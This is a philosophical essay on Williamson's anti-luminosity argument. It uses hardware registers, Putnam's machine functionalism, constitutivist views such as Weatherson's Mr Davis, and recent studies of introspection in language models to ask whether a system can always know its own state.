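The hard-wired register shows that a modally trivial condition is not automatically luminous. "This register holds 1" is not a tautology. A machine that has never read the register, and has no information about its own wiring, may be in no better position to know the register's value than we are to know an unproved theorem. A program that reports 1 without reading anything would always be right, but it would resemble the man in Weatherson's example who guesses a sum correctly.

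The factory sets the write-once register to 1 in some machines and 0 in others, and nothing can change the bit afterwards. A machine can learn something by reading the bit, such as which of two models it is. But if the connection through which the program reads the bit can burn out, the register can still hold 1 when the machine is no longer in a position to know that it does, as in Williamson's example of the forgotten midnight. So the condition is luminous only if the domain excludes such damage, as ours does for now.

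The program jumps to a certain routine only if the last register in the table holds 1, and the routine then records "this register holds 1". The routine can write the same record every time without inspecting the register, and the record will still be correct, because the routine never runs when the register holds 0.

In *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*, Duncan describes a human judgment with a similar structure. A woman attends to how warm she feels and thinks "I feel F", where F is a concept partly made up of that feeling. When the feeling changes, she no longer has the concept, so she can never falsely believe that she feels F. Duncan concludes that Williamson's argument does not apply to feeling F, and that feeling F is a nontrivial luminous condition.

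The routine's record is true because the register's holding 1 causes it. In Duncan's example, by contrast, the feeling is part of the judgment, and in Williamson's example about rain, considering the question makes the condition obtain. If the program later writes a 0 to the register, the old record remains but is no longer true, which is why the table includes the word "nearly".

Smithies calls a condition *transparent* if one is always in a position to know whether or not it obtains. The routine could at most make the machine's condition luminous but not transparent, because it does not run or leave a record when the register holds 0. To know that the register holds 0, the machine would need other code that detects the missing record, or a reader that responds to both values.

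### Which cases count

All these verdicts depend on the domain of cases. If we count only cases in which the routine behind the test is running, its register holds 1 in all of them, so the condition becomes modally trivial. The condition that the first register holds 1 becomes modally nontrivial if we include cases in which an engineer wired that register to 0.

The same method works for any condition that ever obtains, since we can remove all the cases in which it does not obtain. For example, feeling cold is modally trivial if the domain contains only the first minute of Williamson's morning. Williamson includes merely possible cases as well as actual ones, and says that he need not settle the limits of possibility because the cases in his argument are physically and psychologically feasible. One case in which a person feels cold without being in a position to know it refutes luminosity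 in any domain that includes that case, so feasible cases are enough for his argument. But someone who claims that a condition is luminous has to say which cases the claim covers.

Kaplan faced a similar choice about whether to require the agent of every context to be speaking. He objected that this would seem to make "I am in a coma right now" a logical falsehood, since a person in a coma cannot say it, even though people are sometimes in comas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that if facts about what can exist limit the contexts, we need a principled reason for choosing some limits over others.

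Luminosity is a claim about every case in which a condition obtains, so removing cases from the domain can make a condition luminous but can't make a luminous condition non-luminous. Nontriviality requires at least one case in which the condition obtains and one in which it doesn't, so removing cases can make a nontrivial condition trivial but not the reverse. A counterexample to Williamson therefore needs a domain small enough for the condition to be luminous that still contains both kinds of case.

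Such domains are too easy to find. Suppose a domain contains only two cases from the cold morning, dawn and noon. At dawn the woman feels cold and knows it, and at noon she does not feel cold. Feeling cold is then luminous and modally nontrivial in this domain. No one would regard that as a refutation of Williamson, since the domain omits the mid-morning cases that his argument is about.

So we should be able to describe the domain for a register without mentioning what the register holds or whether the machine knows it. "Machines of this design in working order" seems to qualify. "Machines whose register is well away from the transition voltage" is more doubtful, because it excludes the voltages near the transition, which correspond to the middle of the morning.

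### Machines that cannot read their registers

If the domain includes every possible machine, "this register holds 1" is not luminous. Suppose a register controls a warning lamp and is also connected to the circuit through which the program inspects it. If the connection to the inspection circuit burns out, the register can still hold 1, because the lamp still responds to it, but the program cannot detect this. If both connections burned out, no later symbol would depend on the voltage, so the register would hold no symbol and the case would not count against luminosity. To defend luminosity, we therefore have to exclude machines in which something still reads the register but the part that makes the judgments is cut off from it.

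The connection between a register and its program lies inside the machine, so requiring the machine to be in working order covers the whole connection. Excluding machines with a broken connection may look like cheating, since perhaps we could also exclude the blind and paralysed person in Berker's example, who cannot find out that she has hands. But excluding her would not make having hands luminous, because what a person can find out about her hands doesn't depend only on her faculties. Someone with healthy eyes and nerves may wake from surgery with numb, bandaged arms and be unable to tell whether the surgeon saved her hands.

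Williamson allows restrictions on the subject. He notes that a creature without concepts might be in pain without being in a position to know it, and that a defender of luminosity could stipulate that the subject of every case has concepts. Srinivasan describes him as trying to show that a *normal human* can be in almost any condition without being in a position to know it. The woman in Williamson's example is awake, healthy and paying attention, so requiring the machine to be in working order gives it no advantage over her.

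We have to describe a working reader without referring to its success, for example by its circuit diagram and the temperatures and supply voltages at which it operates, and then find out whether it succeeds in every case. If a working reader is by definition one that puts the machine in a position to know what the register holds, then restricting the domain to cases with a working reader guarantees luminosity, and a similar restriction would guarantee it for any condition. The reader also should not be close to failing. If it correctly returns 1 but could easily have been stuck at 1, the machine's judgment is not safe. Excluding the faulty cases from the domain does not make the judgment safe, because safety depends on similar cases whether or not the domain includes them.

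Several philosophers, including Ernest Sosa, have responded to Williamson with another restriction. According to Smithies, they hold that one is always in a position to know that a condition obtains if it obtains in some special way, such as determinately, intensely or to a sufficient degree. Smithies warns that such a response must offer more than what Williamson dismisses as "a pointless compromise". The complaint is understandable for feeling cold, because the restriction excludes the borderline cases that Williamson's argument concerns. A requirement that the machine's reader be in working order, however, excludes machines with broken readers whether their registers hold a 0 or a 1.

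In this domain, the rewritable register holds 1 in some cases and 0 in others, and its value can change while the machine runs. The condition that the register holds 1 is therefore neither modally trivial nor eternal. Williamson could still call it trivial if the machine's judgment makes itself true, which depends on how the machine reads the register, or on the ground that nothing of interest depends on the register's value.

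## How a system reads its own state

In *Minds and Machines* (1960), Hilary Putnam compared a person who reports a headache with a machine that reports being in state A. His machine is a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer that works along a tape one square at a time. A table lists what the machine does for each combination of its current state and the symbol on the current square. *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back* (Hensel 2008) gives an example with one working state. If the square has a 1, the machine leaves it, moves one square to the right and stays in the same state. If the square has a 0, the machine replaces it with a 1 and stops. If it starts on a row of 1s, the machine adds another 1 to the end.

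The table doesn't specify what the machine is made of. Its working state could be a charge in a circuit or the position of a lever, as long as it leads to the right next step. Putnam contrasted such logical states with the machine's physical parts, and suggested that our mental states relate to our brain states much as the logical states relate to those parts.

Suppose we program a machine to print "I am in state A" whenever it is in state A. In *The Boundary between Mind and Machine*, Fei restates Putnam's question of how the machine knows it is in state A, and compares it with the question of how Jones knows he has a headache. In what Putnam called the "evincing" model, the state directly causes the report, without the machine first investigating anything.

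The machine would have to learn about its physical parts in some other way. Following Putnam, Hensel imagines a community of robots that can report some of their internal states but do not fully know how they are built. They discover by experiment that whenever a robot is in state A, its flip-flop 105, a circuit that stores one bit, is on. A robot can report being in state A without any theory, but it needs the theory to conclude that the flip-flop is on. The two reports differ in meaning because the robots use and check them differently. Being in state A might still be identical to having that flip-flop on, just as light turned out to be electromagnetic radiation. For robots of this build, Williamson would say that this is one condition under two guises, and a robot might always be in a position to know that it obtains under one guise and never under the other.

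Richard Rorty's *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014) describes Putnam as explaining how a machine could match the "privacy" of the mental. It is less clear whether the machine thereby knows anything. Fei objects that Putnam simply assumes the machine is automatically informed of its state. Hensel discusses the similar objection that a person usually says "I see red" because he knows he is having a certain sensation, whereas a robot is merely caused to make the sound. Hensel thinks this objection works only against the evincing model, and that a sufficiently complex robot could satisfy any reasonable account of knowing that one has a sensation. Wittgenstein, whose ideas inspired the evincing model, did not think sensations were objects of knowledge.

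The routine described earlier, which runs only when its register holds 1 and then records that fact, fits the evincing model. Its record is reliable, but knowledge would take more than that, since a kettle's whistle is also a reliable sign that water is boiling. To say what else knowledge would take, we need to look at how the value gets from the register to the part of the machine that makes judgments.

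### Stored, available and read

Suppose a machine has a register, R, and a judging program that keeps records about the machine and uses them to answer questions. R *stores* a 1 if it is in the state that the machine's circuits treat as 1. The 1 is *available* to the judging program if the program has an instruction that would fetch it and the wiring for that instruction works. The program has *read* the 1 once it has carried out the instruction and its later steps depend on the result.

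At nine o'clock a sensor writes a 1 into R, and a warning lamp connected to R lights up. If the judging program has no instruction that refers to R, the 1 is stored but not available to the program, even though the lamp's circuit responds to it. If the program has such an instruction but has not yet run it, the 1 is available but unread. At 9:01 the program reads the 1 by copying R into a memory cell, W. At 9:02 the sensor writes a 0 into R, but W still holds a 1, so the program's copy is out of date.

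Reading a state can also change it. In the magnetic-core memory of many 1960s computers, reading a bit erased it, and the machine then had to write it back. Strictly speaking, the read returned the value the bit had held just before it was read.

The working rule was that someone is in a position to know something if they would know it after doing all they are then able to do to settle the question. It's not obvious what a machine is able to do. Its abilities don't include everything its hardware could do under some program, just as a person who could have studied Latin at school, but didn't, can't now read a letter in Latin. But they aren't limited to what the machine will actually do, since someone can be in a position to know that her keys are on the desk even if she never looks there.

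A better answer is to count R's value as available if typing "What does R hold?" would make the machine's present program fetch R and use the result, provided that asking does not change the value. If the program uses R as working space while it processes typed input, the question overwrites the bit, and the machine is not in a position to know what R held before.

Even when a value is available, the machine may not be in a position to know it, because the rule requires that the machine would *know* the value after fetching it. On most accounts, knowing something involves believing it, and fetching a bit does not seem much like forming a belief.

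### Whether reading is believing

A modern processor reads registers billions of times a second. When it adds two long numbers in sections, for example, it reads the carry bit, which records whether to carry a 1 from one section to the next. Hardly anyone would say that the processor believes the carry bit is 1. It uses the bit to compute a sum that is not about the bit.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, using reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. They add that one state can vary with another without being about it.

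The computer scientist John McCarthy was more willing to talk of machines' beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he holds that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs to a machine, if we do it conservatively, and that sometimes we cannot express what we know about the machine's state without doing so. Functionalists can agree, because they define a mental state by its causal connections to stimuli, responses and other mental states. On their view, a machine's record could be a belief if it had enough of the right connections.

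We can test a particular record by asking what calling it a representation explains beyond what we already explain by calling it a reliable link in a causal chain. Singh and colleagues take this question from the philosopher William Ramsey. A bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes, but calling it a representation of the temperature adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for the temperature.

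Whether W passes this test depends on what the program does with it. If W only supplies the next digit of a sum, "a link in a causal chain" describes it completely. Suppose instead that the program stores an entry containing the name R, the value 1 and the time 9:01. It uses this entry to answer questions about R, treats the entry as doubtful when it gets old, and replaces it if a second reading disagrees. Then "it believes that R held 1 at 9:01" explains much of what the machine does, and it would be hard to find a shorter explanation. A machine can come to believe something about R by reading it, although the reading alone is not a belief.

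### Copying and inferring

A judgment about R could arise in three ways. The program could copy R into a separate record, as it does with W. R could itself serve as the record, without any copying. Or the program could infer what R holds from how the machine behaves.

When a program reads register R by copying its contents, the state of R and the copied record are separate, so either can be present without the other. A wire could be stuck at 1, the program could fetch from the wrong address, or the sensor could rewrite R just after the fetch. The program can guard against some of these errors, for example by reading R twice. Under a safety condition on knowledge, whether the remaining errors prevent knowledge depends on how easily they could have happened.

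Inference does not require access to the register. Suppose the judging program cannot fetch R but has a camera pointed at the warning lamp. It can infer from the light that R holds 1, as a visitor to the room could.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a more interesting example. A language model gives a score to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities and picks a word at random according to those probabilities. A number called the sampling temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. If word *i* has score *z*ᵢ, the formula is:

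probability of word *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

For example, with only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the software picks the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 but only 66% of the time at 1.5. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text less predictable and stranger.

The software stores the exact value of the temperature, *T*, but the model has no direct access to it. Comșa and Shanahan tested Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. When they asked it to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one, and it occasionally treated the setting as body temperature. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants, consider what the sentence suggested about its temperature, and finish with HIGH or LOW. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual,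 and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", described the imagery as unconventional, and answered HIGH.

The two researchers count this as a minimal form of introspection. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the temperature affects the style of the sentence, the model reasons about the style, and that reasoning leads to the answer. They say another of their examples does not meet the definition. In it, a newer Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, and they think it was probably imitating human accounts of writing.

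The temperature examples show that this sort of inference is possible, but not how often it succeeds. Comșa and Shanahan say that the model's answers were not always right, and they did not measure its accuracy. Even a perfect reasoner would be limited by the evidence. A high temperature can still produce a dull sentence, and one sentence about elephants could hardly be enough to distinguish 1.5 from 1.4. The model could, however, collect more evidence by writing more sentences.

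Another reader of the same sentence could make the same inference. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any language model could receive another model's conversation and continue it as if it had taken part. So the model infers its temperature roughly as another careful reader would, while a program with permission to fetch *T* could look it up. Whether *T* is available to "the system" depends on whether we mean the model alone or the model together with its software. The combined system stores *T* and reads it at every word, but the model, which answers questions about *T*, is not the part that reads it.

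### A test of introspection in language models

Singh and colleagues accept that self-knowledge by inference is easier to achieve, but they ask about a stronger kind, which comes from inspecting one's own internal states. They set two conditions for it. *Privileged access* requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. *Second-order computation* requires the report to come from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

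Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report their own states. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did this well, so the experimenters concluded that it had access to its own activity. But the groups partly followed the meaning of the sentences, for example by separating descriptions of wrongdoing from innocent ones, so the model could have done well by understanding what it read. When Singh and colleagues used labels without this connection to meaning, the accuracy of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

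A second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly its internal activity favoured each answer. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the model's initial encodings of two words from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". On Google's Gemma 3-27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time about the learned answer and 50% about the false one, while the model itself scored 48% and 42%. This shows that the task did not require the model to have access to its own states, though it does not prove that the model lacked such access.

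In a third experiment, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey altered models' internal states directly through steering, which adds a pattern that encodes a concept to a model's internal activity. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, and the models sometimes detected the injected thoughts. That satisfies the first condition, since the change is not in the input. But the model's state was also unusual on every steered trial, so the models may have detected only that something was odd.

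To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They used 32 concepts, including sushi, Zurich and vagueness, with 500 samples per concept for these misleading prompts and 250 for the best steering settings. In one version of the test, the model could report either an injected thought or nothing unusual. In a second version, it could also report a manipulated prompt.

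With two answers to choose from, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B rarely gave false alarms on ordinary trials and detected some of the injections, but they also labelled many misleading prompts as injected thoughts. With three answers, Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen-3 tended to report that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also did fairly well with two answers but failed with three. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention.

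Singh and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 that had no special training for the task, and they had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey studied. They do not conclude that language models cannot introspect. They mention that Rivera and Africa trained a 32-billion-parameter model to recognize steering, and that it detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms.

A more careful positive result comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to choose between products on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person's choices followed five randomly chosen weights, which the training examples did not state. The models' reports of how heavily they weighted each attribute had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, and training in accurate self-report raised these figures to 0.74 and 0.75. The models could not have guessed random weights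 from common sense, and they gave their reports without seeing their earlier choices. But they may have learned facts about their own preferences during training and retrieved them later, rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that passing the three-answer test would not settle the matter either. Suppose steering makes some internal quantity unusually large, and a large value directly makes the model more likely to say "my activations were altered". The report would be accurate but like the record in Putnam's evincing model. Singh and colleagues would be more impressed if the model also used the detected state to hedge its answers or correct its work, and if the detector responded to interventions that did not make the quantity large.

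Suppose that a machine reports that register R holds 1, and that a 1 in R usually makes the chip draw more current. The report might depend on R itself or only on the current. To find out, an engineer could write a 1 to R while holding the current down, and then a 0 while driving the current up. If we have the machine's circuit diagram, we can often answer this by following the wires.

### Mr Davis

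If the register itself serves as the record, no wire is needed to connect them. Weatherson's defence of luminosity depends on an imaginary person, Mr Davis, who has this kind of arrangement. Mr Davis warms up over a morning, as the woman in Williamson's example does. Weatherson stipulates that a single brain state is both Mr Davis's feeling cold and his believing that he feels cold. His belief therefore doesn't require one part of his brain to track another, whereas most of our beliefs about the world require part of the brain to track something outside it. When the feeling stops, the belief stops too, or becomes the true belief that he does not feel cold.

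Mr Davis can also form ordinary judgments about his feelings by a sort of inner perception. Weatherson calls these *judgemental* beliefs, and calls the beliefs that are identical with the feelings *phenomenal* beliefs. Judgemental beliefs can be complicated, such as the belief that he feels cold if and only if it is Monday, and they can be wrong. He could have both kinds of belief about the same feeling, in different parts of his brain. If he judges that he is not cold when he is, the mistake may prevent his phenomenal belief from being knowledge, although Weatherson thinks he might still be in a position to know that he is cold.

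One objection is that a feeling cannot be a belief, because beliefs have parts, as sentences do, and a feeling of cold does not. Weatherson replies that the best arguments for sentence-like structure in the mind are empirical. People can combine their thoughts in endless new ways, which suggests that the thoughts have reusable parts. If Mr Davis's phenomenal beliefs do not combine in this way, the evidence does not show that they need such parts. Weatherson leaves open whether real people are like Mr Davis.

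Weatherson also offers versions in which the feeling is only part of the belief. The belief could be "I feel φ", where φ is the feeling itself, serving as its own name, or "I feel thus", where "thus" points to the feeling. The second version is more contentious because "thus" might have pointed to something else. A belief that only describes the feeling would not help, since a description can be false of what one feels.

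In *Luminosity Guaranteed*, Barz prefers a version in which the feeling is part of the belief, because identifying the feeling and the belief with one brain state presupposes that the mind is physical. Barz relies on what the philosopher David Chalmers calls *direct phenomenal concepts*, which contain the experiences they refer to. Katalin Balog compares this to quotation. Just as the expression "'tree'" contains the word it refers to, a concept can contain a feeling of cold and refer to feelings of that type. Duncan's woman, who thinks "I feel F", has a concept much like this.

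As in her case, Mr Davis can't falsely apply such a concept after his feeling has changed. Instead, he forms a new belief that contains the new feeling, and this belief is also true, even if he wouldn't notice the difference between the two feelings. But each concept lasts only as long as the experience it contains, and Barz admits that some may doubt that something so short-lived is a concept.

A phenomenal property is one that there is something it is like to have, such as being in pain. In *Phenomenal Properties Are Luminous Properties*, Hall proposes that, impossible properties aside, to be a phenomenal property just is to be a property that one cannot have without knowing that one has it. If properties that entail each other are identical, then being in pain is the same thing as knowing that one is in pain. One of Hall's arguments is functionalist. Injury tends to cause pain, which tends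 to cause worry, wincing and a desire for it to stop. Knowing that one is in pain seems to have the same causes and effects, which is some evidence that the two are the same state.

### Knowledge without an achievement

All these proposals make the connection between a feeling and a belief about it constitutive, so that having one is partly or wholly the same fact as having the other. Barz quotes Srinivasan's view that even such a connection is "insufficient to vindicate luminosity". Even if Mr Davis's belief ends with his feeling, his confidence may fade more slowly, which raises the same problem as the woman's gradual loss of confidence.

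A constitutivist could make the connection closer, so that Mr Davis's confidence cannot outlast the feeling either. But the closer the connection, the less his belief looks like an achievement. When a woman correctly judges that a distant tree is an oak, she might have been wrong, and her good eyesight and familiarity with trees explain why she was right. Mr Davis only has to feel cold to be right. So the constitutivist faces a dilemma. If the belief and the feeling can occur separately, it seems that Mr Davis can feel cold without knowing it. If they can't, we may wonder whether he has found out anything.

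Barz considers a related objection, that even if constitutivism is right, the beliefs it describes may tell their holders too little. A man who puts his hand on top of his head and says "I am this tall" is right, but he has not learned his height. The belief that contains a feeling of cold may be equally uninformative. It uses an example of a feeling to represent a type of feeling, and Mr Davis could apparently do that without any idea which type it is. If so, he could infer little from the belief except that he is having some experience.

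Barz replies that we can point at things without knowing what they are like, but cannot form a direct phenomenal concept that way. A blindfolded woman can point at random and say "This is a tree", and she refers to whatever is there. But to form a concept that contains a feeling of cold, Mr Davis must have that feeling, and so he must have some idea of what it is like. Barz adds that Mr Davis's belief is true only in the small range of situations in which he has that feeling, so it is not trivial in the way that "I am here now" is.

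This answers the charge of triviality, but it answers the complaint about height less convincingly. Barz allows that the idea of what the feeling is like may be impossible to put into words. Mr Davis needs a reusable concept of cold to infer that he should turn on the heating, or that he feels colder than yesterday. Barz grants that the belief "I currently undergo a feeling of cold", which uses such a concept, is not infallible. So classifying the feeling could be an achievement, but Mr Davis could also get it wrong.

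The complaint about achievement is weaker if its only basis is that Mr Davis could not have been wrong. People cannot be mistaken about their own existence, but we do not usually deny that they know they exist. Tyler Burge makes a similar case for self-verifying thoughts. Hall adds that knowing a fact does not in general require that the fact cause the belief, since mathematical facts presumably do not cause our beliefs about them. Mr Davis's critics can still ask whether the state that is supposed to be his belief functions in any way as a belief.

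### A register that reports itself

We can build both kinds of self-report in hardware. Suppose the judging program stores its claims about the machine as lines of memory, and one line begins with a code meaning "R holds". In the first design, the rest of the line is the address of R, so the line in effect means "R holds whatever is at this address". The same line is true whether R holds 0 or 1. Like "I am this tall", it doesn't specify the value, which the program can get only by reading the address.

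In the second design, the line has no address, and its last bit *is* R. The line contains what it describes, as a direct phenomenal concept contains a feeling. If the sensor writes a 1 to R, the line reads "R holds 1", and if a stray particle then flips the bit, the line changes too. Unlike the line with the address, this one differs between the two cases, so a program that uses it can act differently in each.

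The second design does better than Mr Davis in one respect. He has to classify his feeling before he can infer much from it, and he can misclassify it. The register has only two states in normal operation, and one of them counts as a 1 because of how the reader responds to it. When the program uses the line, it treats the last bit as a 1 or a 0 without first comparing it with a remembered example.

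Barz's reply to the complaint about height, on the other hand, does not help the case for the register, because it relies on there being something it is like to have the feeling, and nothing in the circuit diagram suggests that there is anything it is like to hold a 1. Hall's account makes the difficulty worse. If a machine's being in a certain state were the same thing as its knowing that it was in that state, then by Hall's definition the state would be phenomenal, and a one-bit register would be enough to give a machine an experience. Hall could avoid this by denying that the machine knows anything. Someone who thinks the machine does know what R holds would do better to say that its knowledge involves more than R.

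Suppose we cut the wires between R and the judging program but leave R connected to its warning lamp. R still holds 1 and is still physically the last bit of the line, but the program can no longer use the line to answer a question or decide anything. If the machine still believes that R holds 1, then belief requires so little that a pocket calculator could also be said to believe that its carry bit holds 1. If the machine no longer believes it, then R's holding 1 is not enough for the belief, which also depends on the connection to the program. The constitutivist can fairly reply that a machine with cut wires is out of order. But even with the wires intact, the program has to fetch the bit, and the fetch can go wrong in the same ways as copying R into W. The second design therefore saves the program from keeping an out-of-date copy only if the program fetches the bit again each time it uses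 the line.

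## Whether the argument against luminosity applies to a register

Suppose a machine with a register, R, runs from dawn to noon. A sensor writes a 1 to R while the front door is more than ten degrees open, and a 0 otherwise. The door is wide open at dawn, and a draught pushes it shut very slowly over the morning. Every millisecond, the machine's judging program reads R and stores an entry, either "R holds 1" or "R holds 0". The machine uses these entries to answer questions and make decisions. We can grant for now that the entries are beliefs, and ask whether Williamson's argument shows that the condition that R holds 1 is not luminous for this machine.

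The argument's premises carry over easily. R holds 1 at dawn and 0 at noon, as BEG and END require. If the condition is luminous, then whenever R holds 1, the program knows that it does, since reading R is all the program can do to settle the question. MAR becomes the claim that if the program knows in case *i* that R holds 1, then R holds 1 in case *i* + 1. As before, these claims can't all be true.

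### A sudden change in a gradual series

The door hardly moves in a millisecond, so each case is very similar to the next. At one step, though, the door reaches ten degrees and the sensor writes a 0, so R changes from 1 to 0 and the entry changes from "R holds 1" to "R holds 0". If the program knew what R held in the earlier case, MAR is false at this step, though true at all the others. The argument relies on every step to get from dawn to noon, so one false instance among 21.6 million blocks it.

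A bit cannot change gradually, but that alone does not defeat the argument, because the series is gradual in the door's angle. The cases on either side of the change differ only in a tiny movement of the door, one bit and the effects of that bit. Williamson counts cases as close when one could easily have happened instead of the other, and these are close because a slightly stronger draught would have put a 0 in R a millisecond earlier. The program is still safe from error, like the person who watches the child in Williamson's example. It could not easily have believed that R held 1 when R held 0, even though R could easily have held 0.

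Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Luminosity Everywhere* (2006) makes the general point that safety does not require a case of knowledge to be surrounded by true belief, a stronger requirement that Schwarz calls Padding. A case of knowledge could instead border on a case of disbelief, if the subject switches from belief to disbelief exactly where the condition stops obtaining. A commenter on the post replies that Williamson stipulates a gradual loss of confidence. Williamson can stipulate this about the woman who warms up, but if we stipulated it about our program, we would be describing a different program.

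Such a program is easy to write. Suppose it relies on "R holds 1" to a degree equal to the share of 1s among its last hundred readings, and cannot consult any single reading. It counts as believing that R holds 1 when the share is at least 80%. When the sensor writes a 0, the share falls to 99%, then 98%, and so on, so for 20 milliseconds the program falsely believes that R holds 1. Its last true belief, a millisecond before the change, was therefore unsafe, and the condition is not luminous for it. This example differs from the first only in that the program has similar beliefs in similar cases.

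### Dispositions to believe

Srinivasan defends MAR twice, each time combining a safety requirement with a claim about how our beliefs vary between similar cases. Her first defence uses the ordinary safety requirement. Even if the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold, she might have gone on believing it a millisecond longer. If there is a similar possible case in which she has the sensations she actually has in case *i* + 1 but believes that she feels cold, her belief there is false, and this makes her actual belief in case *i* unsafe.

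Srinivasan appeals to our dispositions to show that there is such a case. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it contains a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999, even if she doesn't form the belief. More generally, if we believe something in one situation, we have some disposition to believe it in very similar situations. This empirical claim is very plausible for people.

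The premise the argument requires is not true of the first program. The program is disposed to store the same entry when R's voltage is slightly lower but R still holds 1. When R holds 0, however, it has no disposition to store "R holds 1". Smithies states the premise as a limit on discrimination: one's confidence cannot differ too radically between close cases. The program's confidence differs radically between the cases just before and just after R changes from 1 to 0.

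A defender of the argument could reply that these two cases are not very similar. Srinivasan allows that completely lacking the disposition to believe the same thing in two situations is part of what makes them dissimilar. If "similar" is used this way, her premise about dispositions is true of the program too. But the morning then contains a step between dissimilar cases, and safety requires nothing across that step, so the argument is blocked at the same place. She thinks it would be perverse to call neighbouring moments of the cold morning dissimilar. This seems less perverse for the register, because a different reading can send the program to a different instruction.

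Berker objects to the premise about similar possible cases on other grounds. Applied repeatedly, it seems to imply that someone could feel as if she were in the centre of the sun and still believe that she felt cold. Berker doubts that such a being is possible. Srinivasan answers that many small differences add up to a large one, so this case would be very different from the cold morning. Perhaps the person has undergone long psychological priming, or a philosophical theory has taught her to distrust her own inclinations. Such remote errors do not stop the rest of us from knowing that we feel cold. Similarly, the possibility that a technician could swap the reader's outputs does not make a correctly wired machine's readings unsafe.

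### Matched confidence

The first defence assumes that the woman could believe that she feels cold without feeling cold. Srinivasan's second defence is for opponents who deny this because they think that the feeling and the belief are constitutively connected, as in Mr Davis. It uses a stricter safety requirement, on which one knows that a condition obtains only if it obtains in every sufficiently similar case in which one is equally or only slightly less confident that it does. Confidence here again means reliance, not betting odds.

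On this requirement, the woman may not know that she feels cold even if she stops believing it exactly when she stops feeling cold, because her confidence fades more slowly. Srinivasan again adds an empirical premise, that we are disposed to have similar degrees of confidence in very similar situations. MAR then follows even if people could never be wrong in believing that they feel cold.

Berker tries to show that this requirement is too strict with a subject whose confidence perfectly matches her feelings. Let us measure the feeling of cold in invented units, freezons. She feels 50 freezons at dawn and −50 at noon, and at every moment

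confidence that she feels cold = (freezons + 50) / 100

Suppose a person believes she feels cold when her confidence that she does is above 80%, and feels cold when her feeling of coldness is above 30 freezons. If her confidence is 80.01% at 30.01 freezons and 79.99% at 29.99, the belief and the feeling end together. The stricter requirement implies that she does not know she feels cold at 30.01 freezons, because she is almost as confident at 29.99, where she does not feel cold. Berker calls this charge of unreliability "daft", since her beliefs seem as reliable as they could be.

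Srinivasan replies with the example of Henry, who watches a glass fill with water. His confidence that the glass is at least half full always equals the proportion that is full. When it is only a fifth full, anyone can see that it is less than half full, but Henry is still 20% confident that it is at least half full. He judges the water level poorly, even though his confidence always matches it. Berker's subject has the same fault. At 0 freezons she is well past feeling cold, yet she is 50% confident that she feels cold.

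Henrietta watches glasses drain. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near 0% until it is almost half empty, then climbs steeply and reaches 80%, her threshold for belief, when it is exactly half empty. So she never falsely believes that a glass is at least half empty, but just before the halfway point she is 79% confident that it is. If she were making several independent decisions at that moment, we could expect her to rely on this falsehood in some of them. Srinivasan concludes that a moment later, when the glass has just become half empty, Henrietta does not know that it is.

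Another of Srinivasan's examples is more convincing. Mirra looks at a row of real barns with a row of fake barns behind it. She is 70% confident that the first row consists of barns, which is just enough for belief, and 69% confident that the second does. She has no false belief, but it sounds odd to say she knows the first row consists of barns.

Berker anticipates that a defender of the requirement might demand a sudden drop in confidence, and compares this to demanding a perfect warning light. A light that turns red when a room gets too hot changes colour continuously, if very quickly. If reliability required it to change discontinuously at exactly the right temperature, no real light would be reliable, yet we are right to rely on such lights. Srinivasan thinks this exaggerates the requirement, under which even Henry can know that a glass is at least half full when it is nearly full. It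 rules out knowledge only close to the boundary. This is a fair objection, but luminosity requires knowledge there too.

### The jump from 0% to 80%

Suppose that Henrietta's confidence that the glass is at least half empty jumps straight from 0% to 80% at the moment when it becomes half empty. Srinivasan concedes that this condition is then luminous for her. In the similar cases just before that moment, she has no confidence in the falsehood that the glass is at least half empty, so nothing in those cases makes her belief unsafe. Her confidence can vary on either side of the boundary, as long as it jumps exactly where the condition begins, in all very similar cases as well as the actual ones.

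The first program's confidence jumps in this way, between 0% and 100%. If its entry is "R holds 1", it relies on that entry whenever it needs a premise about R. If its entry is "R holds 0", it never relies on "R holds 1". The voltages in the circuit do pass through intermediate values, like the colours of Berker's light. But each later stage of a digital circuit pushes an intermediate voltage towards one of the two ranges, and the program has no partly written entry that it could partly rely on.

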